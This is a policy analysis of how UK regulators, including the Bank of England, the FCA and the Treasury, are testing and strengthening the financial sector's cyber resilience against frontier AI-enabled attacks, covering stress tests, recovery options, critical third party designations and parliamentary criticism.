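### Wrong payees and stalled settlement

The 2022 test involved firms that provide or use a British retail payments scheme. In the scenario, an attacker had altered data about who should receive payments. Switching to another payment route is little help in such an attack, because a bank using the same false details still pays the wrong person. The Bank concluded that firms needed ways to limit the harm to customers, such as giving them credit, as well as other ways to deliver payments. It also wanted firms to have people with the right expertise ready to coordinate the industry's response. After this test, the FPC accepted that missing its end-of-day deadline for payments could sometimes be safer.

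The 2024 test covered wholesale markets, where financial firms deal with one another. The Bank of England asked firms to model three variants of a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of transactions. They had to consider how the disruption could spread through missing money, failed operations and lost confidence.

In July 2025, the Bank reported that firms did not understand well enough how their own decisions could protect or harm the wider system. They also had a weak grasp of the FPC's impact tolerance, which is worrying because the FPC first set it in 2021 and firms are unlikely to plan around a deadline they do not understand.

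The findings also covered disconnection from payment systems and clearing houses. The Bank wanted firms to understand what cutting each link would involve, so that they could keep some links open where the risk allowed. A bank that can process only some of its payments may need to send those that matter most to the financial system first, which raises a legal concern because other customers may feel unfairly treated. The FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies to such choices.

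The lessons about recovery also apply to AI-enabled attacks, although neither scenario required an AI attacker. However, AI could make simultaneous attacks on several firms more likely and leave less time to discuss what to do.

These tests also depend on firms' own beliefs about their defences, which may be wrong. The Bank's CBEST scheme checks those defences directly. Testers choose their methods using intelligence about real attackers, then try to break into a firm's live systems. This can reveal weaknesses the firm did not know about, but it cannot show how other firms would react to a break-in. Business Quarter reported in November 2026 that the Bank was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers could now do. Without that update, a firm could pass a test based on outdated attacks and overestimate its security.

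### How AI entered the tests

CMORG, the industry group that the Bank chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance, set up an AI Taskforce in 2024. According to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to MPs from the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden, the taskforce reviewed existing guidance on using AI safely and drew up a model for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms. It also wrote two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, which firms could use in their own tests.

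The 2025 report only mentioned future stress tests on AI-enabled threats as a possible source of information. Three months later, the FPC approved objectives for its future tests. It would use them to look for weaknesses across the sector, examine how well firms could respond and recover together, and help firms understand their part in managing systemic risk. The tests would also cover more than payments and settlement.

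The first test under these objectives began in April 2026 and simulates the failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers, with no AI attacker. It is still useful preparation for AI-enabled attacks, because in the FPC's middle scenario for frontier AI, published that July, large banks also lose a supplier they share. In October, CMORG ran a related industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud company.

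The Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027, about 15 months after the test began. METR estimated in early 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 13-fold between the start of the test and publication. The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test, and if that test takes as long, its findings will not appear until 2028. Participants will learn from the workshops before the findings are published.

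The Bank has at least changed what it wants to test. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, wrote to MPs on 9 July that future work would probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms and their suppliers at once. It would also need to consider whether existing plans for working together would be fast enough.

The authorities scheduled their own exercise for December 2026, on how they would coordinate their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. If five banks need help on the same morning, the authorities can't give each one their full attention, so it is better to settle beforehand who decides which bank comes first.

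### What the authorities ask of firms

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They wrote that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. They asked firms to act in five areas:

- Governance and strategy: boards should understand the risks well enough to set direction, and spending should reflect the threat, including from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether their insurance is adequate.
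- Vulnerabilities: firms should be able to assess and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, without causing outages in the process.
- Third parties: firms should know which outside services and pieces of code they rely on, including open-source software, and be ready to repair flaws that others find in them.
- Protection: firms should limit what an intruder could reach, and consider automated defences that work as fast as an AI attacker.
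- Response and recovery: firms should be able to restore their services quickly.

On recovery, the authorities referred firms to practices they had published in October 2025, drawn mainly from large, complex firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) noted that the most mature firms now measured their impact tolerances by the value and volume affected as well as by how long a disruption lasted. This makes sense because an hour without payments does far more damage on a busy day than on a quiet one.

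The joint statement added no new expectations, but existing rules require firms to stay within their impact tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption. Bailey wrote that frontier AI raises the level of severity that counts as plausible. A bank that met the March 2025 deadline by preparing for one slow-moving attack may therefore have to prepare for a faster and wider one to comply with the same rule.

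In November 2026 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation on draft cyber guidance. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027. The draft explains how existing requirements on governance, operational risk, resilience and suppliers apply to cybersecurity, but adds no new rules.

Alongside the draft, the regulators published a separate set of non-binding "effective practices" on AI, which the consultation does not cover. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the regulators want firms to monitor their systems continuously, starting with those that face the outside world, instead of relying on periodic searches for flaws. They want firms to look for badly configured systems and other gaps as well as faulty code.

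They also encourage "hot patching", which means installing patches automatically without interrupting the service. This would relieve some of the burden of constant patching, but a hot patch can still be faulty. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 reached millions of machines quickly because the company could distribute it automatically. Firms that patch this way need a way to try a change on a few machines first and reverse it if it fails.

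The regulators were similarly cautious about AI tools for defence. An advanced model can give different answers when a firm runs the same assessment twice, so staff have to check its findings. They wrote that human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes", so it isn't enough for an employee to approve whatever the model suggests.

In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that vulnerability management and patching had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI. The figure does not measure how quickly firms fix vulnerabilities. Financial News reported that firms notified the FCA of more incidents in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, but it did not report how many involved AI.

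"Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive. There is a good case for this, because consultation alone takes more than three months and a detailed rule about patching could be out of date before it came into force. But a firm can welcome guidance and do little about it, so much depends on whether supervisors use the existing rules against firms whose recovery plans no longer match the threat.

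Smaller firms also need help. CMORG held a webinar for regulated firms in May and issued guidance on frontier AI in June, with support from the NCSC. In July the Bank launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where financial institutions with access to advanced models share experience with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. The Bank has published an article from the forum, *Frontier AI*, which firms outside the forum can also use. It covers the design of "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and sets its limits.

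### Rebuilding from scratch

Bailey also told MPs that the Bank was considering whether firms' recovery capabilities were still good enough. He said it might expect more for the systems behind the services most critical to financial stability.

The first is a "bare metal rebuild", in which the bank starts with empty hardware, cut off from the infected network, and reinstalls everything from copies it trusts. Restoring a damaged program from a backup and continuing to use the same machines, as a bank normally might, is risky if the intruder has also tampered with the operating system or the accounts that control the network. The bank has to keep the trusted copies out of the intruder's reach. It also has to practise the rebuild, because a large bank's programs depend on one another and may start only in a certain order.

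A rebuild gives a bank clean software but does not show whether the previous day's balances were correct. It would not have solved the 2022 scenario, in which payments could still go to the wrong people even though the software worked. It could also miss the FPC's end-of-day deadline.

The other option, a "stand-in facility", could help with the deadline by providing a minimum level of service while the main system was down. For instance, it might send only the most urgent payments, or let customers withdraw a small amount based on the last balances the bank trusts. Bailey did not specify who would run or pay for it. If it used the same software as the main system, one flaw could disable both, and if many banks shared it, it would need enough capacity for all of them on the same day. Still, this option looks more promising for payments, because customers would have a basic service even if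 the bank took days to rebuild.

### Suppliers under direct oversight

A bank has limited control over a flaw inside its cloud provider. Parliament therefore created the critical third party regime in 2023, which lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten UK financial stability. The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

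It has now designated nine companies. The first four, which came under oversight on 13 July 2026, were the relevant British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The government said in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) that the regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. This oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

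The Treasury designated five more critical third parties on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the government expects the total to remain small. That leaves a gap, since an attacker may prefer a little-known supplier with weak security. Bailey acknowledged that some important technology suppliers would not meet the threshold for designation, and the authorities still rely on banks to check those suppliers.

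### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Much of this came after sharp criticism from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the MPs accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. They called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and the FPC to use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury if necessary.

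Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge in the Bank's reply of 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. She pointed to the Bank's surveys, its meetings with firms and the work of CMORG's taskforce, and wrote that the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. On designation, she said Treasury officials were gathering evidence. Most of the letter was about firms' own use of AI and the effects of AI investment on markets, with only a few sentences on AI-enabled attackers.

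After reading both replies, the MPs responded more favourably to the Bank than to the Treasury. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), they criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year.

The Treasury has since met the demand on cloud providers, more than five months before the deadline, but it has not clearly met the demand on AI companies. The nine providers designated in July include Microsoft and Google, which both supply AI, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. More companies could be added. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) described the July designations as part of a rolling programme, with more expected as the risks evolve.

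The Bank has also only partly met the MPs' demand for stress tests. The frontier AI scenario planned for 2027 covers cyber and operational disruption, but the MPs had asked about market shocks. For those shocks, Breeden offered the Bank's own scenario analysis and simulations of AI trading agents that might all sell at once. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was still considering a wider test.

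"Wait and see" therefore described the Treasury more fairly than the Bank, although the Bank will not include a frontier AI scenario in its main resilience test until two years after the 2025 report. The authorities moved faster after Mythos Preview appeared, issuing their joint statement within six weeks.

Designating an AI company, as MPs have demanded, would offer limited protection against AI-enabled attacks. The regime is designed to keep a supplier's services to finance running, not to stop criminals from using the supplier's model to attack banks. Designation would matter if banks came to depend on one company's model to find and fix their security flaws.
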